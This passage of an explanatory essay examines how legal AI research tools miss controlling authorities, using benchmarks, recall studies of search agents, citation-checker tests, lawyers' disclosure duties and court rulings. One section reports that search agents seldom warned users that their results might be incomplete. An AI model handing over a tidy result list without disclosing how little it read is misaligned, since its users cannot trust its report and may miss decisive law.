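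The vendors used a narrower definition of hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", a claim Magesh and colleagues accept only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Thomson Reuters claimed that RAG had reduced hallucinations to nearly zero, and one of its executives appeared to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. By that definition, none of the errors in the previous paragraph would count.

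These products have changed since 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. In October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI published a comparison of three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 questions of US law. As a baseline, experienced lawyers supplied by a law firm answered the same questions without generative AI. The trade press article *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were absent. Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. ‘The Big Players Didn’t Play’* adds that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results may be better than those of the whole field.

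All four AI products scored within four points of each other and were at least as accurate as the lawyers, according to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*. This is good evidence that the tools were useful, but it doesn't show how many authorities they missed, because lawyers can miss cases too.

### Legal Research Bench

In October 2026, Vals AI published a stricter test, *Legal Research Bench*. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed 413 questions on US law, spending about four hours on each. For every question, they listed the criteria a correct answer must meet (9.4 on average), including the authorities it must cite. Each criterion is worth one to three points, and at least one three-point criterion covers the central conclusion.

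An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and its links lead to the authorities it names. For the Hartford question, the criteria would presumably include the 2009 decision, so an answer that omitted it would fail even if the rest was correct. This makes the test much more sensitive to omissions than the earlier ones.

The thirteen models, all released between February and June 2026, worked as agents that could search the web and CourtListener, read the documents they found and take up to three hours per question. GPT-5.4 graded the answers. In a check on 341 criteria, it agreed with the majority of three lawyers 87.4% of the time, slightly above the lawyers' own agreement rate of 83.4%.

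| Model | Fully correct | Share of points earned | Fully correct without tools | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 75.4% | 6.5% | 22 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 2.9% | 112 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% | 94 |

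The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the points but answered only 42.9% of the questions fully correctly. Much of this gap arises because a fully correct answer must meet every criterion. An agent with an independent 85% chance of meeting each of nine criteria would meet all nine only 23% of the time. Opus 4.8 did better than that, so its misses must be concentrated in some of the questions.

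The omissions were often important. Across all thirteen models, 27% of answers passed and 29.5% missed at least one three-point criterion. Another 4.3% met every criterion but failed the source check. The remaining 39% or so missed only criteria worth one or two points, but many of those criteria also required a particular statute, rule or controlling authority.

The 29.5% is therefore not the rate of missed controlling cases, because it includes answers that drew the wrong conclusion from the right case and excludes answers that omitted a controlling authority worth only one or two points. Vals AI does not report how often agents failed to find an authority or how often they found it but misread it. The agents' search traces could be used to separate the two.

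### Conflicting authorities

Agents did worst on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states. They answered 20.4% of these 116 questions fully correctly, compared with 29.9% of the others, and every model did worse on them. These questions had slightly fewer criteria than the rest, so longer lists of criteria do not explain the difference. After adjusting for the number of criteria, the number of sources and the area of law, the odds of passing were still about a third lower.

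The Hartford question, with its two conflicting Connecticut decisions, belongs to this group. The agents passed 25.6% of the 25 questions specifically about conflicting precedents, close to their overall rate of 27.2%. With so few questions, the 95% range is wide, from 14% to 38%. Their lowest pass rate was 17.9%, on 27 questions about whether courts agree on a point.

Questions about whether a precedent was still valid were no harder than average, at 29.0%. This is better than one might expect, since overruling decisions are difficult to find by similarity. Agents can search for a case by name and read later opinions, which may explain part of the result. The agent may also know to check because the question raises the issue, whereas the Hartford lawyer has no reason to suspect a conflict.

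### What the tools contributed

Vals AI also ran every model without tools, so each had to answer from its training alone. The share of fully correct answers fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Opus 4.8 dropped from 42.9% to 8.7% but still earned 63.0% of the available points. The models' training evidently covered a good deal of general law, and searching helped most with the specific rules and authorities that complete an answer. A high share of points is therefore weak evidence of a thorough search.

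In the withheld-precedent experiment, by contrast, retrieved text made answers less accurate. Unlike the agents in *Legal Research Bench*, however, those models could not search for what was missing.

The lawyers who wrote the test's criteria may have missed an authority, as with any gold set, although at least one other lawyer reviewed each question. They also chose questions with objective answers, which excludes much of the law that lawyers argue about. The agents had no access to Westlaw, Lexis or a commercial citator, so their scores do not measure how well those products work.

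### Newer models

Vals AI maintains a leaderboard that uses only 208 of the questions, which it keeps private. On 5 November 2026 it listed 91 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first, passing 116 questions (55.77%). Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for second, each passing 115 (55.29%). Opus 4.8, the best model in the paper, passed 91 of the same 208.

The best score is now 12 points higher than the best in the paper, but the leading agent still fails 44% of the questions. A company's newer models do not always score higher than its older ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4%, below GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50.5%, below Opus 5. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since a score near 50% on 208 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

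Results also vary by area of law. The best models passed 80% of the health law questions, but none passed more than 45.5% of those on family law, where the average was 15.9%. Family law in the United States is mostly state law, like the law on tenants, but there were only 22 family law questions, so it is unclear whether state law in general is harder for agents.

### Does searching more often help?

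In *Legal Research Bench*, the models that searched most were not the most accurate, even though more searching gives an agent more chances to find a missing authority. Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy with about 29 tool calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 made 112 and was fully correct on only 15.5% of questions. The leaderboard shows a similar pattern for cost and time. Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Fable 5.1 got the same score, but Muse Spark 1.3 Max took about five minutes and cost $0.59 per question, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 57 minutes and cost $23.06.

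In one of the public sample questions, a haulage company in Virginia has leased two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The trailers break down, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt before repairing them. The haulage company wants to know whether it can stop paying the finance company. Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls, 117 of them web searches, and met every criterion, but failed because it cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never searched the case-law database and earned 76% of the points. Opus 4.8 made 38 calls and cited eight valid authorities, but missed one criterion. The five models that passed made between 37 and 45 calls.

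These comparisons are between different models, so they do not show that extra searches are useless. A weaker model may search more because it fails to identify a good result that would lead a stronger model to stop. Running the same model several times with different search limits would test whether extra searches help. In the paper, Vals AI ran each model once per question, with the same time limit for all.

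What the agent does after a search also matters. The traces suggest that the stronger agents spent more of their effort reading and checking authorities and less on new queries.

### Searching a whole collection

To be sure that no authority is missing, an agent would have to find every relevant document. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tests whether agents can do this on ten collections from law, medicine, programming and fact-checking. The full collections contain between 4,676 and 290,956 documents, about 5% of which are correct results. Each document has a label from an existing dataset, so the researchers could calculate recall without searching for missed documents.

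The researchers tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra, in the company's Codex software, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent could write and run programs to search the files but had no internet access. For every task, each agent searched ten random samples, each containing half of the collection, for a total of 100 runs per agent. For comparison, they had a cheaper model, GPT-6-Luna, read every document in one of these samples per task.

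| System | Recall, all ten tasks | Recall, CLERC | Recall, CaseHOLD | Precision, all ten tasks | Cost of one run of all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 62.8% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 64.9% | $36 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 69.6% | 74.0% | 33.6% | 65.0% | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 77.2% | 34.2% | 60.9% | $317 |
| GPT-6-Luna, reading everything | 80.8% | 80.1% | 56.0% | 43.5% | $29 |

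The agents could usually recognise a correct document. In sets of 100 documents, half of them correct, they found about 93% of the correct ones. The additional correct documents they missed in the large collections were therefore mostly ones their searches had not returned.

The two OpenAI agents typically read a small sample, wrote rules based on words and patterns, and had a program apply those rules to the whole collection. Excluding repeated text, they processed only 6% to 8% as many tokens as the collections contained. On CLERC, CaseHOLD and one of the fact-checking tasks, 84% to 98% of the correct documents they missed had never reached the model. When most of a correct document's text reached the model, the agents included the document in their results 91% of the time.

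Opus 5.5 usually divided the collection among dozens of copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and combined their findings. This raised recall but also cost, partly because the agents read some material more than once. On CLERC it first filtered the passages by keyword, and most of the correct passages it missed never reached either model.

GPT-6-Luna had almost the same average recall as Opus 5.5 at less than a tenth of the cost, and it was also cheaper than both OpenAI agents. Its precision was lower, so a user would have to discard more irrelevant documents. That may be acceptable to a lawyer who fears missing a controlling authority.

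Reading every decision in a national database is not practical, though. In the tasks with long documents, GPT-6-Luna cost about 13 cents per million tokens of text. At that rate, reading ten million decisions of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $13,000 per question. If only 3,000 decisions come from courts that bind the judge, as in the earlier Hartford example, reading them all would cost about $4. The model could still miss the decision that matters, since it missed a fifth of the correct passages in CLERC.

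### Larger collections and unreported gaps

Zhang and colleagues also ran the same tasks on collections of different sizes, which none of the retrieval tests compared earlier did. When the collection grew from a tenth of its full size to full size, average recall fell from 80.0% to 48.4% for GPT-6.1-Sol and from 84.3% to 53.1% for GPT-6-Astra, but only from 84.2% to 81.2% for Opus 5.5. The OpenAI agents did not read more as the collection grew, and they relied more and more on rules that missed unusual documents. This supports the suspicion that results from small legal collections overstate how much a system would find in a national database, at least for systems that read only a small part of it.

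The agents also differed in how often they told the user that the search might be incomplete. The two OpenAI agents did so in the final message in 16 of their 200 runs. In one of those runs, the agent reported that it had individually reviewed only 6,150 of 145,478 records. In 72 of 100 runs, Opus 5.5 acknowledged that its results might be incomplete, and in another 27 it mentioned some limitation of its method.

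The instructions asked only for a file of results, not a report on coverage. An agent might disclose more if the user asked how much it had read. But a lawyer who receives a tidy list with no warning could easily assume it is complete, as the lawyers in the STAIRS study did.

### Masked citations and ordinary research

Of the ten tasks, CLERC is the closest to finding case law. Zhang and colleagues took about 60,000 passages from federal decisions, each citing one of 77 cases on police searches and related subjects. They masked the citation in the middle of each passage and every other reference to the same case, but left citations to other cases visible. The agent then had to find all passages whose masked citation was to *Terry v. Ohio*, a case on when police may stop and search someone, and do the same for three other Supreme Court cases.

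This reverses the usual order of legal research. The agent starts with a well-known case, whose full opinion is in the collection, and looks for later passages that discuss it, whereas the tenant's lawyer starts with a set of facts and needs a case he has never heard of. Removing the names also makes the task artificially hard, because a keyword search or a citator would otherwise find most of the passages immediately.

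The number of correct results differs too. Each of the four cases has between 2,244 and 5,063 correct passages in the full collection, while the Hartford question may depend on a single decision, so a recall of 77% is a poor guide to the chance of finding that decision. The labels in CLERC also don't reflect which court issued a decision or whether it is still good law.

The test measures whether an agent can recognise a legal rule when the text does not name its source. Agents that rely on keywords will have trouble with this.

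CaseHOLD is less relevant to the problem of missing authorities. Each document is an excerpt from a US decision that cites an earlier case and describes its holding. The researchers replaced about 4% of these descriptions with incorrect ones, and the agents had to find them all. Recall was 24.0% to 34.2%, so an agent that checks a large set of filings for misdescribed cases may miss most of them. Part of the difficulty is judging the descriptions, since the agents found only 80% of the incorrect ones even in a set of 100 documents.

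The labels contain mistakes. When the researchers had GPT-6.2-Sol review 1,000 results that had counted as wrong, it classified 58.5% as correct and mislabelled in the original datasets. The share was 63% for CaseHOLD and zero for CLERC. Precision is therefore higher than the table shows for most tasks. The effect on recall is uncertain because nobody reviewed the documents that the agents had left out.

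### Checking tools against a government survey

The US Department of Labor publishes an annual comparison of state unemployment insurance laws, which takes a team of lawyers more than six months to compile. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) turns the 2023 edition into a test called LaborBench. LaborBench covers statutes and not court decisions, but unlike the other tests, it has produced recall figures for tools from Westlaw and Lexis.

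In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the survey tools that Westlaw and Lexis sell for comparing the laws of all fifty states, and STARA, a research system that some of them had helped to develop. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given state lets unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business.

STARA divides a state's code into provisions and adds the definitions, cross-references and higher-level provisions that each one depends on. A keyword filter then removes provisions that seem unrelated. A language model examines every remaining provision, not only the top-ranked ones as in ordinary RAG.

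| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard RAG system from the earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw's survey tool | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the government survey | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The accuracy of standard RAG is 70% in the abstract but 66% in the results table. Either way, it did better than both commercial products.

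Westlaw's tool had the highest recall because it answered yes so often. On 596 questions it reported a law that the government survey did not list, and when the researchers checked a sample of 47 of these, only 5 were correct. It often cited provisions on a related subject that did not answer the question. The tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to give it a shorter version of the background information that the other systems received. Lexis+ AI, by contrast, missed about seven in ten of the laws in the survey.

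STARA initially appeared to have made 181 errors of the same kind as Westlaw's. When the researchers read the statutes, they found that 135 of these were real provisions that the government's lawyers had missed in their survey. West Virginia law, for example, allows the state to deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, but the survey omitted this provision. Correcting the survey raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%.

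The same figures suggest that the government's lawyers had found at most about 83% of the provisions. STARA's precision and recall imply that the survey contained about 660 "yes" entries for these questions, and adding the 135 missing ones brings the total to about 795. The researchers did not recheck questions that both STARA and the survey had answered no, so the lawyers' true share may be lower and STARA's corrected recall of 89% is probably too high. They also checked all of STARA's apparent false positives but only a small sample of those from the commercial tools, so the correction favours STARA somewhat.

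STARA's omissions had two main causes, neither of which better ranking would have fixed. The keyword filter removed some provisions with unusual wording before they reached the model. Two of the 40 question types accounted for about a third of the misses, and in both, the states expressed the same idea in very different terms. In other cases the rule was in a regulation or an agency's policy, and STARA searched only statutes.

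Lexis+ AI's answers also depended on how many states the user asked about. The researchers repeated 24 questions in a mode that covers up to three states. Half of the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. The sample is small, but it suggests that a lawyer who needs the law of one state should not rely on a fifty-state survey.

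## How can a missing authority be caught, and who is responsible for it?

The usual safeguard against AI errors in legal work is a citation checker, software that looks up each citation in a document and flags any it can't find. Some versions also use a language model to compare quotations and descriptions with the cited opinion. In the Hartford example, a checker would report no problem, because both cited decisions are real and the answer does not cite the 2009 decision. Removing bad citations can raise an answer's precision but not its recall.

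### What citation checkers find

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested how well language models do this job. They planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI was unlikely to have written them. They also added 300 descriptions of holdings written by language models, and only 42 of these descriptions were correct. The tested models worked mostly as agents that could search CourtListener and the web. The table shows the share of errors that two of the tested models found in the 390 test excerpts.

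| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation to a case that does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misdescribed content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Omitted authority | not tested | not tested |

GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained errors. Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of the passages it flagged contained errors. The paper's conclusion calls misdescribed content the hardest error for every system, but five of the six agents did worse on page numbers, which free databases often lack.

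A citation checker can itself cause an omission. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A lawyer who deletes every flagged citation without checking it could remove a real controlling authority.

Free Law Project's guide to checking AI's legal work has the same gap. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, lists four kinds of mistake and what catches each:

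- For a fake citation, the remedy is CourtListener's free Citation Lookup.
- For a misstated case, it is a careful reading of the opinion.
- For a case that is no longer good law, it is a citator.
- For a weak argument, it is a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

The last group includes arguments that the AI dropped, which are the items on the list most similar to a missing authority. But a lawyer can know the client and the case well without knowing about a 2009 decision on a burst pipe.

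### A second search in one full database

Finding an omission requires looking beyond what the answer cites. The most direct way is to search one complete database with terms the lawyer has chosen, limited to courts whose decisions bind the judge. The times and result counts in the following examples are invented.

The plain search described earlier, for "withhold rent" and "notice", ranked the 2009 decision twelfth of thirty results. At two minutes per result, the lawyer reaches it after about 24 minutes and finishes the list in an hour. From a quick look at its opening pages, the decision would seem to be about damages, so the lawyer has to check the passages where the search terms appear.

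This check depends on wording. If the 2009 opinion describes a tenant who "suspends payment", the search will miss it, just as the paralegals in the STAIRS study missed documents about an "unfortunate situation". Several searches with different terms reduce the risk. The lawyer also needs to know which database the AI tool used, because searching the same collection again cannot fill a gap in its coverage. Including unpublished decisions, such as the 2015 ruling, also helps.

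### Following citations from a known case

Another check is to follow citations from a decision the lawyer already has, reading both the cases it cites and the later cases that cite it, which a citator lists.

Neither direction leads directly from the 2023 ruling to the 2009 decision. Suppose also that no later judge has rejected the 2023 ruling because of the 2009 decision.

Following citations in two steps may work. Suppose both decisions cite a 1978 case that first allowed Connecticut tenants to withhold rent. The lawyer goes back from the 2023 ruling to the 1978 case, then forward to everything that cites it, including the 2009 decision. If the 2023 ruling cites 15 cases and later courts have cited each of them 40 times, the second step produces up to 600 decisions to read. Keeping only those from Connecticut's appellate courts that contain the word "notice" might leave 20.

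The method fails if the two decisions have no cited source in common. It is also weak for very recent decisions, which no later court has had time to cite.

Software can suggest citations in a similar way. *Context-Aware Legal Citation Recommendation using Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes methods that use the citations already in a document from those that use the text around the place where a citation would go. The first could repeat the Hartford judge's mistake if courts that cite the same cases also tend to overlook the 2009 decision. The second could favour heating cases again, because the text is about heating.

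### Asking for adverse authority

The lawyer can also ask the research tool for decisions that support the landlord, for example, "Which Connecticut decisions hold that a text message is not sufficient notice?" An agent might then search for "written notice" or "letter" and find the 2009 decision. This takes only a few minutes, but the tool still uses the same databases and cut-off. If deduplication has deleted the decision from the index, the tool won't find it however the question is worded.

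A general question such as "Is anything missing?" is probably less useful, judging by a study of medical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave language models the transcript of a consultation and a note summarising it. Some notes lacked a fact from the transcript, and others contained an added or altered one. They measured how often each of eight checking methods scored a flawed note below the correct version. The results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance.

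Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped more than rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers, which made little difference. One version of this check found 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct notes. Another found 36.9%, still missing almost two thirds, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct notes.

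Legal research is harder in one respect, because the transcript contained the missing fact, whereas the model answering the Hartford question never received the 2009 decision. A list can still show where to look. The lawyer might ask for the highest Connecticut court that has ruled on each of these points:

- whether a tenant may withhold rent over a repair
- what form the notice must take
- where the tenant must send it
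- how long the landlord has to respond

For the second point, the tool would name only a trial court. That is a good reason to look for an appellate decision, since the form of notice must come up often.

### Reserved places and search logs

The provider of a research tool can make omissions less likely by reserving places for certain results. Suppose the tool first fills four of its ten places with the highest-ranked chunks from courts that bind the judge, then fills the other six with the highest-ranked remaining chunks. Of the eleven chunks ranked above the 2009 decision, three come from other decisions by those courts, so the 2009 decision takes the fourth reserved place and reaches the model. If those three were already in the top ten, only one result from another court is dropped.

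The number of reserved places matters, because the decision would still be lost with three instead of four. The tool must also have the name of the court that will hear the case, and its database must label each decision's court correctly. Reserving places cannot help a decision that was not among the original 200 candidates. The tool can also reserve places for each database, which would protect a decision that one database ranks first and the others rank low. A lawyer whose tool offers neither option can run the same question twice, once without restrictions and once limited to the binding courts.

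A search log lets people check what the tool did. It should record each database, query and filter, and the reason for discarding each candidate, such as "duplicate" or "below cut-off". In Hartford, if there were no duplicates beyond the two, the log would list 188 other discarded chunks. Sorting them by court would put the 2009 decision in a short list from the Connecticut Appellate Court. Storing a log costs little, but somebody has to read it.

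A log would also have shown the State Farm lawyer whether the tool had searched Westlaw. The log cannot list decisions that no search returned, but the random sample of rejected documents described earlier can reveal some of them.

### Software that suggests missing cases

Some products check a finished brief for missing authorities. According to LawNext's *AI-Driven Brief Analysis Comes to Westlaw, But Does It Differ from Competitors* (2019), lawyers could use a tool called CARA to find cases missing from an opponent's brief or their own. Its success led other companies to build similar products, including vLex's Vincent and Westlaw's Quick Check. Quick Check accepts any document with at least two citations, so it would accept a draft citing only the 2023 ruling and the Massachusetts decision.

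Thomson Reuters (2019), which owns Westlaw, advertised an "Omitted Authority" tab that lists highly relevant cases an opponent did not cite. A later version for judges, Quick Check Judicial, compares the briefs in a case and suggests relevant authority that neither side cited, according to the company's own blog (Legal Current, *Quick Check Judicial*). The Hartford judge needed such suggestions in 2023. Thomas, Vacek and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quick Check* that the system draws on Westlaw's legal taxonomy and its editors' case summaries. These could link a case about a burst pipe to one about broken heating if an editor had filed both under notice by tenants.

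These descriptions come from the vendor or its employees, so they are not independent evidence that Quick Check finds controlling cases. The closest independent test, *BriefMe* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), removed case citations from briefs filed in the US Supreme Court and had software find the missing case among 24,525 opinions. The best method put it in the top five only 31.5% of the time. The test did not include the commercial products.

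Like CLERC, the test accepts only the case originally cited, but it is still easier than checking a real brief because a marker shows where the citation was. In a separate task, the researchers removed a heading from a brief's table of contents without marking the gap. Llama-3.1-70B identified the right place only 18% of the time. Both results predate the current models, which may do better.

### The duty to disclose and the duty to search

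The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adapt into binding rules for their lawyers. Rule 3.3(a)(2) forbids a lawyer to knowingly keep a damaging authority from the court. It applies when four conditions are met:

1. The authority comes from the controlling jurisdiction.
2. It is directly adverse to the client's position.
3. The opposing lawyer has not disclosed it.
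4. The lawyer knows of it.

The North Carolina State Bar's *Duty to Disclose Adverse Legal Authority* (2018) interprets that state's version of the rule as extending the duty to statutes and regulations, but not to authority that does not bind the court. On that reading, if the tenant's lawyer finds the 2009 decision and the landlord's lawyer does not mention it, the tenant's lawyer must disclose it. The landlord's lawyer need not disclose the 2023 ruling or the Massachusetts decision, since neither is controlling.

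A lawyer who discloses an adverse decision can still challenge it. A 1935 ABA opinion already allowed this, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority*. The tenant's lawyer, for example, could argue that the 2009 rule covers burst pipes but not loss of heating.

The fourth condition excludes a lawyer who never found the decision. Knowledge is also hard to prove, although the North Carolina opinion notes that it may be inferred from the circumstances. In *State v. Tyler* (2001), an Alaskan lawyer failed to cite a leading case in which he had been the attorney. A search log could also be evidence of knowledge. It would be strong evidence if it showed that the lawyer opened the 2009 decision, but much weaker if the decision appeared only in a list of discarded results that the lawyer never read.

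A lawyer who misses an authority is not excused by having failed to look for it. Rule 1.1 requires competent representation, including the "thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary" for the case, and Rule 1.3 requires diligence. Legal ethics specialist Jan Jacobowitz told the ABA Journal that awareness of adverse authority is a matter of competence. Under an official comment on Rule 3.3, reproduced in Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.3*, lawyers need not give a neutral account of the law but "must recognize the existence of pertinent legal authorities".

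Rule 1.1 requires reasonable preparation, not a perfect search. Missing an obscure decision after several careful searches is therefore easier to defend than relying on a single AI answer. In Hartford, an hour's search of the state's appellate decisions would have found the controlling case, so the tenant's lawyer would struggle to argue that the check was too burdensome.

The ABA applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Oregon's bar issued a similar opinion in 2025 on subjects including competence, supervision and court filings (NWSidebar, *Oregon Issues Ethics Opinion on AI in Law Practice*, 2025). A critic in the National Law Review objects that the ABA opinion allows less checking when a lawyer has experience with a specialised legal tool. The critic wants lawyers to independently verify citations, quotations, holdings and case analysis every time, but none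 of those checks would reveal an omitted case.

### Court rulings on AI-assisted work

Recent rulings also focus on what lawyers cite. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (November 2025), a Minnesota judge found that a lawyer's failure to check the authority in his brief raised a question about his competence, and she referred him to the state's disciplinary office (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to "Cite-Check … the Cases Cited by the Other Side"* (2026)). According to the ABA Journal, she also found it "troubling" that the opposing lawyer had not noticed the nonexistent cases, but she did not sanction him.

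The Oregon Court of Appeals' decision in *Williams v. Honl* (2026) is closer to the problem of missing authorities. A lawyer used generative AI for research and drafting, and six of the nine cases in the brief did not contain the quotations or legal rules attributed to them. The court ordered the client's attorneys to pay $8,044.25 towards the other side's legal fees. It said that generating a brief with AI and then "simply cite-checking" it "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law".

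The conditions for filing a new brief were narrower than that statement. If the same lawyer submitted it, she had to certify that she had drafted it without generative AI, read every source it cited, and verified that each one existed. She did not have to certify that she had looked for adverse authority. A rule change described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* has the same limit, since it requires filers to verify that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited".

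*Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) contrasts the Oregon opinion with *Dec v. Mullin*, decided three weeks earlier. In that case the Seventh Circuit, a federal court of appeals, reminded lawyers that they can submit whole briefs to Westlaw or Lexis for citation checks. The two courts do not necessarily disagree, because the Seventh Circuit was discussing how to avoid inaccurate citations and the Oregon court what competent practice requires. Neither had to decide whether a lawyer is at fault when every citation is accurate but a controlling case is missing.

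No reported ruling or bar opinion from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly address an authority omitted from AI-assisted work, although one may exist among less accessible orders and state bar opinions. Such cases would be hard to identify. If the landlord's lawyer produces the 2009 decision, the tenant may lose, and the judge has no need to ask how the tenant's lawyer did the research. Charlotin's database would not include the case either, because it covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material.
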